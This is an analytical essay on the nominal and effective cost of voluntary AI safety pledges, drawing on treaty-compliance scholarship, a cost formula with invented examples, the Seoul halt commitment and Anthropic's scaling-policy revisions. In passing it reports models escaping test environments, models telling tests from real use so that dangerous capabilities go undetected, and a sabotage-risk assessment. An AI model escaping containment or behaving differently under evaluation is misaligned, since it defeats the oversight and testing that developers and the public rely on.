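# Nominal and effective cost of voluntary AI commitments

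## The pledges and the meaning of depth

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises about safety that AI companies make without being legally required to, usually at a government's invitation. The promise to let governments examine new models before release has come to affect release dates, though it looked like a formality in 2023. Companies have rarely had to act on what looked like the most demanding promise, to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. These examples raise the question of whether readers can judge from a pledge's wording how much effect it will have.

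### Who promised what

The series began on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight commitments at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity;
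2. share information on managing AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics;
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways of telling users when content comes from AI, such as a watermark, a detectable signal in the content itself;
6. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate;
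7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop and deploy advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

According to the announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki, eight more companies joined in a second round that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024.

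Government testing became part of the commitments in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The countries attending signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several governments and leading developers agreed that state bodies should test new models before and after release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits set beforehand.

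The most prominent American pledge since then is an accord dated September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI and which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in early December to deadlines of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 for the main steps, but the pledges remain voluntary.

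On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse observed in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

### Compliance and depth

Compliance with these pledges means conduct that matches what they say, whether or not they caused it. Depth is how far a commitment makes a party depart from what it would have done without it. If a company has tested every model for years, it complies with a promise to test from the day it signs, but the promise has zero depth because it doesn't change what the company does. The distinction between compliance and depth comes from a 1990s dispute among scholars about why states seem to keep most of their treaties.

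One party to that dispute was the "managerial" school, as its critics called it. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that when a state falls short of its obligations, it has very often made no deliberate decision to cheat. Managerialists pointed instead to ambiguous treaty language, a state's lack of means to carry out the treaty, and social and economic changes beyond its control. They argued that punishment does little to address these causes and can damage relations that the parties will need later. Their remedies were better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency, which makes cheating less attractive because others will probably find out. Chayes and Chayes wanted overall compliance to be acceptable given the interests the treaty protects, not perfect.

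Chayes and Chayes thought that no empirical procedure could establish how well states comply with treaties in general, and they treated the propensity to comply as a working assumption, more plausible and useful than the cynical alternative. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still considered compliance a fair first approximation to a treaty's effectiveness.

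Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good and enforcement rare, but denied that this makes enforcement unimportant. They illustrated the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier pieces, Haydn in place of Mahler or Stravinsky, to avoid embarrassing themselves. She can't judge the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty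 of the music.

States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Parties therefore tend to sign only what they already do or find easy, and their good compliance record reflects this selection effect as much as any readiness to make sacrifices. The effect can be even stronger for company pledges, because a company can help write the text and decline to join if it dislikes the result. For example, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all helped develop the Dumfries House Principles, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

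To account for the difficulty of a treaty, Downs and colleagues defined depth in two ways. Ideally, depth is the share of the possible joint benefits that an agreement captures. If perfect cooperation would leave the parties better off by 100 units and their agreement secures 30, its depth is 30 percent. Because the benefits of a perfect agreement are very hard to identify, they used a working definition of depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". The rest of the discussion of AI pledges uses "depth" in this second sense.

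The two definitions can differ on how deep an agreement is. Where cooperation has little to offer, even an excellent agreement will change little, so the working definition understates its depth. The working definition can also overstate depth, as with a burdensome reporting rule that counts as deep even though nobody learns anything from it and it captures almost no joint benefit.

Downs and colleagues found several treaties that fit their suspicion. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides were planning. Most of the large emissions cuts associated with the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before it was ratified. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke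 it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues offered some of these cases as counterexamples, not as a representative sample. The cases show that a good compliance record can accompany shallow promises, but not how often it does.

### The missing baseline

Measuring depth in the working sense always requires a baseline, an estimate of what the signatory would have done without the pledge. Downs and colleagues suggested two rough ways to estimate it. One uses the party's conduct at the time of signing, and the other projects its earlier rate of change forward. The choice can determine whether a pledge appears to have any depth. Suppose a company ran 10 safety tests two years ago and 20 last year, and now promises to run 40 this year. The promise adds 20 tests if the baseline is last year's conduct, but none if the company was on course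 to double its testing every year.

A baseline can also go out of date. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required steep cuts by any earlier standard, but Downs and colleagues hesitated to call them deep because the baseline was the behavior of a Soviet system that was disappearing. They likened using that baseline to judging NATO by comparing Germany's conduct after World War II with its conduct during the war.

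The September 2026 accord is hard to assess for a similar reason. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presented it as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Mascellino noted that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, which gave these companies their own reasons to tighten controls. The accord may look demanding compared with their practice in 2023 but require little beyond what they would have done that autumn anyway, which nobody outside the companies can observe directly.

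The July 2023 commitments raise the same difficulty. Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* treated the launch as adding weight to the pledges. But the promise to share information may equally have described a project already under way, since companies rarely build a joint organization in five days. The talks that led to the pledges may have prompted that project, and the dates alone cannot settle whether they did.

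Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the commitments did not explain how safety test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore test a model, find serious problems, release it anyway and still comply with the testing commitment. A pledge can also change more than it requires. Downs and colleagues noted that the depth a treaty achieves may be quite different from the depth of its terms, and they measured the terms because those are the standard for judging compliance. For a voluntary pledge with loose terms, the achieved depth is more informative but harder to measure.

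### Nominal and effective cost

A similar distinction applies to cost in money, time and lost opportunities. The nominal cost of a pledge is what it would cost to carry out exactly as written, compared with doing nothing. Its effective cost is what it actually costs the signatory, compared with what the signatory would have done without the pledge.

The last of the eight White House commitments is to develop and deploy advanced AI for society's benefit. Its nominal cost, measured against doing nothing, is probably the highest on the list because it calls for building advanced AI, but its effective cost is close to zero because that is already the companies' business.

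With other pledges, the gap between nominal and effective cost depends on who signs. If a pledge calls for safety tests costing $10 million a year, that is the nominal cost for every signatory. A company that had planned to spend $8 million and raises its spending to $10 million bears an effective cost of $2 million. A company that had already planned to spend $12 million bears no effective cost. A third company plans to spend $8 million, signs, and still spends $8 million. It has broken its promise and saved $2 million, unless someone notices and it suffers for that. The pledge's text is the same in all three cases, so a reader can't work out the effective costs from the text alone.

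Effective cost can also exceed what the wording suggested. An agreement to let officials test a model seems to require only some staff time and a secure connection, but it can also delay the launch. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary 30-day window for US agencies to review the most cyber-capable models before launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, but a company that waits out the window with a finished model loses a month of sales.

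That example also shows why cost and depth need separate names. The company that waits changes its conduct only slightly, since it still runs its own tests and launches the same product a few weeks late, but the delay may be very expensive if a competitor launches in those weeks. A company that has always kept its test results secret makes a large change when it starts to publish them, yet if the tests already exist and reveal nothing useful to rivals, the expense is mostly that of writing them up. In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues used, deeper cuts always bring a stronger temptation to cheat, which makes it easy to overlook that depth and cost can diverge elsewhere.

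High compliance does not prove that a promise cost little to keep, either. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three or more times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Owners had to buy new equipment and give up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school counted this as a success for its methods. Downs and colleagues replied that a ship without the right certificate could now be barred from port or detained, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. This penalty gave owners a reason to obey an expensive rule. The September 2026 accord has no comparable penalty. If its signatories all comply, low effective cost is therefore a more likely explanation than it was for the tankers, though a company's fear for its reputation could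 also play a part.

The promise to halt is harder to assess on any of these measures because it takes effect only after a finding that a model's risks exceed the limit and that the company cannot reduce them. Until then, the company complies by carrying on, and the promise's effective cost is at most the cost of checking whether those conditions have been met. If they are met, the company may have to give up a product and perhaps its market position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their statement is good evidence that halting alone would be costly, but not that a company would accept that cost. A compliance record from years in which the conditions were never met is not evidence of that either.

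## How the cost of keeping a pledge is worked out

Like the promise to halt, some other pledges have a cost that depends on events, such as whether a test reveals a danger, an official asks for a delay or a competitor is about to launch. Working out the effective cost of a pledge therefore means estimating its cost in each situation that might arise and averaging the results.

### The formula

The cost K of keeping the pledge in a situation s is the cost of the pledged conduct minus the cost of what the company would have done without the pledge. K includes lost sales as well as money spent, and it is zero if the company would have done the same anyway.

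The company can also break the pledge. It then avoids K but bears the breach cost, B, which might consist of lost customers, hostile officials or staff who resign. A company that considers only its own interest will choose the cheaper course, so it pays K or B, whichever is smaller. Weighting each situation by its probability, p(s), and adding up gives the effective cost, E:

E = sum over all s of p(s) × min(K(s), B(s))

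The idea of a choice between performing and paying comes from contract law, where some scholars think a contract gives the promisor that option, as Posner and Sykes explain in *Efficient Breach of International Law* (2011). Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement in 1897, when he wrote that the duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Posner and Sykes applied this reasoning to treaties, arguing that a breach is desirable when performance would cost one party more than it is worth to the others, provided that the breaching party bears the losses it causes them.

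Voluntary AI pledges don't meet that condition, because they give nobody a right to damages. If a company skips a promised test, the added risk falls mostly on other people. B reflects only the part of their displeasure that reaches the company, so a breach can do the company little harm even when it is very bad for everyone else.

If B is less than K, the company breaks the pledge and behaves as it would have without signing, but it still incurs B. The pledge therefore has an effective cost but no depth.

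The legal scholar Andrew Guzman's theory of why states obey international law is useful for breaking B down. According to Thompson, the theory rests on reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. For an AI company, reciprocity would mean that rivals drop their own promises in response. Retaliation could be a canceled government contract or a new law, and a damaged reputation would make it harder to find partners later.

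All of these depend on somebody noticing the breach. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, noted that a remedy meant to deter every breach has to remove the gain from it, allowing for the chance of detection. If a known breach would cost a company $500 million, but there is only a one in five chance that anyone finds out, the figure to enter for B is $100 million. B is therefore reduced less for promises to publish something than for promises about security inside the company, since anyone can see that a document is missing.

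### Why effective cost departs from nominal cost

The simplest reason for a gap between nominal and effective cost is that the company was already doing what it promised, possibly because of earlier pledges. In an overview updated in July 2026, Anthropic reported "considerable overlap" in the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it follows. If three pledges each call for the same $5 million testing program, their nominal costs total $15 million, but the company pays only $5 million. The third pledge adds no cost as long as the company would have kept the first two without it. Any error in the baseline carries over into K.

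A conditional promise has a low effective cost if its trigger is unlikely, even if carrying it out would be expensive. Often the company itself judges whether the trigger has occurred. The formula should then use the probability that the company declares the trigger met, which may be well below the probability that the danger exists. The more carrying out the promise would cost, the stronger the company's motive to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

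Breaking a pledge may also cost little, and a company that wrote its own pledge can instead rewrite it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic revised that policy in 2026. A company that can revise its pledge bears only the lowest of three costs: that of keeping the pledge, breaking it or changing it. Changing it probably costs less than openly breaking it in most cases, because the company can choose when to act and give its reasons. Similarly, Posner and Sykes treat withdrawal clauses and reservations in treaties as legal ways for states to avoid commitments that have become too costly.

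Effective cost can also exceed nominal cost, because a pledge may expose a company to consequences that its text doesn't mention. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts how a US export directive led Anthropic to suspend two new models for under three weeks in June 2026. After the suspension, the Center for American Progress described the government's framework for early access as "voluntary" in name only. Losses from such a suspension belong in K only to the extent that the pledge made them more likely. If officials would have restricted the company's models without the pledge, the loss appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out.

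### Two invented pledges

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. A company is considering two pledges and assumes that everyone would notice if it broke either one.

Under the preview pledge, a government body examines a new model for 30 days before launch, which the company can fit into its normal preparations. Staff time and equipment cost $2 million, but the company would have spent half of that on outside testing anyway, so the pledge adds $1 million. There is a 90 percent chance that this is the whole cost, and a 10 percent chance that officials find a problem and ask for 20 more days, during which the company loses $15 million a day in sales. In that case, K is $301 million. The company waits because launching against the officials' wishes would cost it $1 billion in government business and goodwill.

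Under the halt pledge, the company promises to abandon a model if the risks exceed a set limit. Abandoning the model would cost $10 billion, while breaking the promise would cost $200 million. There is a 1 percent chance that the company declares the limit exceeded, in which case it breaks the promise because that costs less.

| Pledge | Situation | Probability | K | B | Choice | Share of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
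| Preview | No hold | 90% | $1 million | $1 billion | Keep | $0.9 million |
| Preview | 20-day hold | 10% | $301 million | $1 billion | Keep | $30.1 million |
| Halt | Limit not declared exceeded | 99% | $0 | $200 million | Keep | $0 |
| Halt | Limit declared exceeded | 1% | $10 billion | $200 million | Break | $2 million |

The preview pledge has an effective cost of $31 million, and the halt pledge has an effective cost of $2 million. A reader going by the wording would rank them the other way around, at $2 million and $10 billion. Allowing for the 1 percent chance that the halt is triggered reduces the $10 billion to $100 million, which still makes the halt pledge look more expensive. To rank them correctly, the reader also has to know that the company would rather pay $200 million than stop.

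The pledges also differ in depth, or how much they change conduct. The preview pledge delays some launches, while the halt pledge changes nothing. The halt pledge's $2 million is the expected cost of breaking it.

The preview pledge would become the cheaper of the two only if the chance of a hold fell below about one in 300, so the estimate of that chance can be quite wrong without changing the ranking. The ranking is more sensitive to the breach cost of the halt pledge. If that cost rose above $3.1 billion, the halt pledge would become the more expensive one, though the company would still break it. The company would stop only if the breach cost exceeded $10 billion, and E would then be $100 million.

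An average also doesn't show the spread of outcomes. In the example, a preview costs the company either $1 million or $301 million, never the average of $31 million. A small developer that could not survive the larger loss has reason to fear the pledge more than its average cost suggests.

### Depth and enforcement

The company in the example keeps its pledge only if breaking it would cost at least as much as keeping it. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the penalty needed to secure a promise grows as the promise becomes deeper. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut them, but each would gain more, for a while, by raising its own tariff again while the other sticks to the deal. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by also going back to high tariffs for some number of periods. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit one period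 away is worth 95 percent of the same benefit now.

Cheating doesn't pay if the immediate gain is no larger than the value of the cooperation lost during the punishment. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating and v the benefit that the treaty brings each country per period. A punishment of n periods is then enough if:

g ≤ v × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

For a punishment lasting two periods, the sum in parentheses is about 1.85. For one that never ends, it is 19, because later losses count for less and less. Even endless punishment therefore fails to deter a country that would gain more than 19 times the treaty's per-period benefit by breaking the treaty.

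Downs and colleagues found that a treaty cutting tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment, and that the deepest cut that endless punishment can sustain is 37.19 percent. Deeper cuts fail because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the utility function in their appendix, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the benefit of a small cut rises roughly in proportion to its size.

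In the model, no cut lasts without punishment. By the same logic, a company would do only what it already wanted to do under a voluntary pledge that nobody enforces in any way. Real pledges usually have some enforcement, because customers, employees and officials can all react to a breach. But their reaction limits K, and stricter wording may not raise that limit. Suppose that breaking a pledge would cost a company $50 million, however the pledge is worded. The company would keep a pledge if compliance cost $40 million. If campaigners persuaded it to sign a stricter version that cost $60 million, it would break that pledge and return to its old conduct, so the stricter version would produce less change, unless the company could soften the reaction by complying in part.

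Downs and colleagues' point that a penalty has to match what the violator gains, not what the victims lose, also applies to AI. A breach that endangers millions of people needs no special penalty if the company saves little by it, while a less harmful breach that saves the company a billion dollars needs a very large one. Their figures don't carry over, because the 37.19 percent depends on the utility function they chose, and tariffs are reciprocal in a way that many company pledges are not.

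Some agreements need no penalties because no party gains by leaving them. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the example of common rules for bank transfers between countries. An agreed format for reporting AI incidents might work the same way. A promise to delay a product does not, because each company would prefer that only its rivals kept it.

Downs also reported evidence from 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for nonbinding arbitration, and ten specified sanctions or other means of enforcement. The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74, which fits the theory. But the measure of depth, which Downs called crude, counted all the change in behavior since signing, including change that would have happened anyway. The correlation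 also doesn't show whether penalties caused the deeper cooperation or whether governments that already intended to make large changes were more willing to accept penalties.

Enforcement plays a similar role in a model built for AI. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated a race for a large prize in which developers either take safety precautions in every round or skip them. Precautions take money and time, while skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, a dilemma arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions, but skipping them spreads because it is more profitable.

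Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to be safe, with a penalty that slowed anyone who broke the promise. Developers could also decline to promise and take risks openly without punishment. When punishment slowed the cheater much more than the punisher, the promises greatly reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma range. When it slowed both equally, some developers promised safety and then cheated. The result depends on two features that the White House commitments of 2023 lacked: a promise that binds only if both sides make it, and a sanction that slows the violator's research.

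Downs suggested why governments gave the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, demanding terms but weak penalties. They expected to benefit from free trade in most years, but they knew they might want to protect an industry in a bad recession and could not specify in advance when. They therefore preferred penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. An AI company that cannot tell what a halt would cost in three years has the same reason to want a low B. In the formula, B is the most the company can lose in any situation, so a weak penalty works like insurance. This may help to explain why companies accept severe wording in pledges that nobody enforces.

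### Where the formula is weak

The probabilities are guesses. If the chance of a hold in the invented example were 2 percent instead of 10, the preview pledge would cost $7 million, not $31 million. Government previews of AI models are too recent to provide a long record for estimating that chance, and companies usually keep their own estimates private.

K also changes after signing. Downs and colleagues, although they were arguing for enforcement, conceded that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Better automated testing lowers K for a testing pledge, while a closer race between companies raises it for any promise to delay.

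B is even harder to estimate. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, argued that the effect of reputation on a state's calculations varies. A government with two years left in office will discount damage that its successors have to bear, and a new government can repair its predecessor's reputation more easily if others expect it to behave differently. The damage may also stay within one field, so a state that violates a human rights treaty may still receive invitations to join trade agreements. The same probably holds for companies. A chief executive who is about to leave or needs to raise money within months may care little about how much others will trust the company in five years.

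Politics can change both the cost of keeping a pledge and the cost of breaking it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock market launch warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The prospectus also warned that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). If officials resent a company's caution, keeping a safety pledge becomes more expensive, and breaking it may even win favor. A change of administration could reverse both effects even if the pledge stayed the same. However, companies have legal reasons to list many possible risks in such filings,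 so the warnings are better evidence that the risk exists than of its size.

Brewster's more serious objection was that nobody had a good way to measure the harm from a lost reputation. Without one, the theory can explain any outcome: if a state keeps an expensive promise, its reputation must have been worth more than the expense, and if it breaks the promise, its reputation must have been worth less. The formula for E has the same weakness, and can predict what a company will do only if B is estimated from something other than the conduct the formula is meant to explain, such as the value of the contracts that a breach would put at risk. The formula also leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should. One could count a bad conscience as part of B, but that would make B even harder to measure.

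The formula leaves out the benefits of signing a pledge. A 2008 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, observed that states gain reputation by joining a prominent treaty that costs them nothing, and lose it by refusing to join. Companies may also sign in the hope of avoiding regulation. If signing the preview pledge spares the company a law that would have cost it $50 million, signing is worthwhile, although the effective cost is still $31 million and a hold would still cost $301 million when it came. A company may therefore sign a pledge that it expects to be expensive if refusing would cost it more. If breaking the pledge would revive the law, the $50 million also counts toward B, because the company would lose that benefit along with its reputation. Praise received at signing does not count toward B, because a later breach cannot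 take it back.

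## How wording raises or lowers the cost of a pledge

Wording affects what a pledge costs, though a reader who judged the two invented pledges by wording alone would rank them in the wrong order. A pledge can specify its scope, its trigger, the required action, a deadline, who judges compliance, and how the company may amend it. Few AI pledges specify all six, and the signatory usually decides whatever they leave open.

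### How single phrases change a promise

The White House commitments of July 2023 apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", in the definition that Ee and O'Brien quoted. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model without testing it if the model only equalled its rival's best. The word "frontier" has since caused disputes. The promise to label AI-generated content also leaves out text.

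Other phrases remove most of what a pledge requires. In 2023 the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", but as Ee and O'Brien noted, the announcement gave no details on how they should decide whether to release them. Meta, which let anyone download some of its most advanced models, could continue to do so. The phrase rules out leaks and thefts, which every company wants to prevent anyway, so its effective cost is only that of any extra security it prompts.

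In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. A safety framework explains how a company will manage severe risks. The promise is mild, since writing a framework takes little effort and the wording doesn't specify how strict it must be. But it has more force because it names a specific document and a deadline, which makes a breach obvious.

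The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The count doesn't show how many would have done so without the promise. Williams and Freund consider the frameworks a foundation for later laws, including California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company that writes down its practices can therefore help create a legal duty that it didn't have when it signed.

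### The Seoul promise to halt

The most severe promise in the Seoul text is that, "in the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. A threshold is the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The promise has no expiry date.

The companies set the thresholds themselves. The law firm Freshfields read the text as requiring each company to state which risks it would consider intolerable. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have some input, but none has a veto. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps a novice start a pandemic. Both have signed the same wording, but the first company is likely to reach its threshold much earlier.

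Each company also judges whether its model has crossed a risk threshold. Companies may proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". This wording usefully puts the burden on showing that a model is safe enough, so a company with inconclusive test results should not proceed. But a company must abandon a model only if no safeguard would work, so one that expects to find a better safeguard soon can argue for continuing.

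Outsiders have limited means of checking these judgments. According to AGORA's copy, companies should give specific examples of intolerable risks, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies should also be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company weighs that benefit itself. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in its assessments, but it could meet this requirement by stating that they don't.

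An honest company can also miss the trigger. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The effective cost of the invented halt pledge can depend heavily on who decides whether the limit has been exceeded. The earlier figure of $2 million assumed a 1 percent chance that the company declares the limit exceeded. Suppose the true chance of exceeding it is 4 percent, and the company admits it in only a quarter of those cases. If an outside body made the finding instead, the pledge would be triggered four times as often. Defying that body might also cost more, say $1 billion instead of $200 million. The effective cost would then be $40 million for the same promised action.

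Even so, the company would break the promise rather than lose $10 billion, so the outside judge would raise the pledge's cost without giving it any depth. If the company could rewrite the promise in advance, at a cost of $50 million in public criticism, the effective cost would fall back to $2 million.

Under the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish their reasons. This clause applies to the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise to halt. A company could therefore argue that it may drop the promise as long as it explains why. It would remain bound to the three general outcomes that the paragraphs serve, such as managing risks effectively. A critic could answer that changing an approach is different from abandoning a commitment, and the text is ambiguous on this point.

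Less drastic conditions have had visible effects. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards costs far less than abandoning a model, so a company is more likely to follow through. Some of these companies might have added the safeguards without any pledge, to protect the public or to avoid lawsuits.

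### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise of this kind before Seoul, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its safety procedures. The word "implicitly" is weak, but pausing training sacrifices much more than delaying a release.

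Anthropic revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Some early revisions dealt with precise terms that the company had not met. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The explanation is plausible, but the episode also shows that exact deadlines make small breaches visible, which gives a company a reason to loosen them.

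In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by adding a footnote. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against, and the footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Defending model weights against a company's own skilled employees is difficult and expensive, so the footnote may have saved Anthropic more money than many of the policy's longer passages required it to spend.

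By early 2026 the trigger was becoming hard to apply. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The necessary assessments were more subjective than the company wanted, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without declaring the threshold crossed. The uncertainty created some work for Anthropic but did not lead to a pause.

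Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the old commitment to pause. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, argues more fully that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

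The argument is reasonable as an account of risk, but keeping the promise would also have been very costly in the situation it describes. The two explanations are hard to separate, because competition makes pausing alone both less beneficial for safety and more costly.

Part of the old promise survives in conditional form. Anthropic has adopted what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the promise in Han and colleagues' model that binds only if both sides make it. The condition will probably be met less often than the old trigger. But if everyone stops together, each company loses fewer customers, so Anthropic might keep this promise in a situation where it would have broken the unconditional one, and the weaker wording could then have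 more depth.

The April 2026 revision stated that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Every company already has that freedom, so the sentence has a nominal cost of zero. New targets in the company's safety roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic promises to grade itself openly against them. If it misses a target, it loses some credibility, but it breaks its promise only if it hides the result.

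Other terms became firmer. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers now need its approval. At the highest threshold, for models that automate AI research, at least one reviewer must be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". These duties cost less than a pause, but they are more likely to change what the company does because they apply without anybody having to stop work.

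Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI contributions plausibly double the rate of progress. The second test sets a high bar, because doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In the company's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in effective scale would have to bring a gain of about 81-fold. But the test applies if Anthropic either observes or *expects* the doubling, and the word "expects" means the company can't wait for proof. The plans attached to the threshold include security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and external review, but no pause.

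In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company believed it had broken its commitments by rewriting the policy. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic can defend the rewrite on the text alone, since it had always described the policy as a living document. The reaction shows that amending a promise has a reputational cost even when the rules allow it, but not how large that cost is.

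The pause promise may still have had an effect. Anthropic says the policy was a "forcing function" that pushed the company to build safeguards in time. A promise to stop can change conduct long before its trigger, if the company spends money to avoid ever having to stop. But Anthropic has an interest in describing its policy this way, and an outsider would need its internal budgets to check the claim.

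### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

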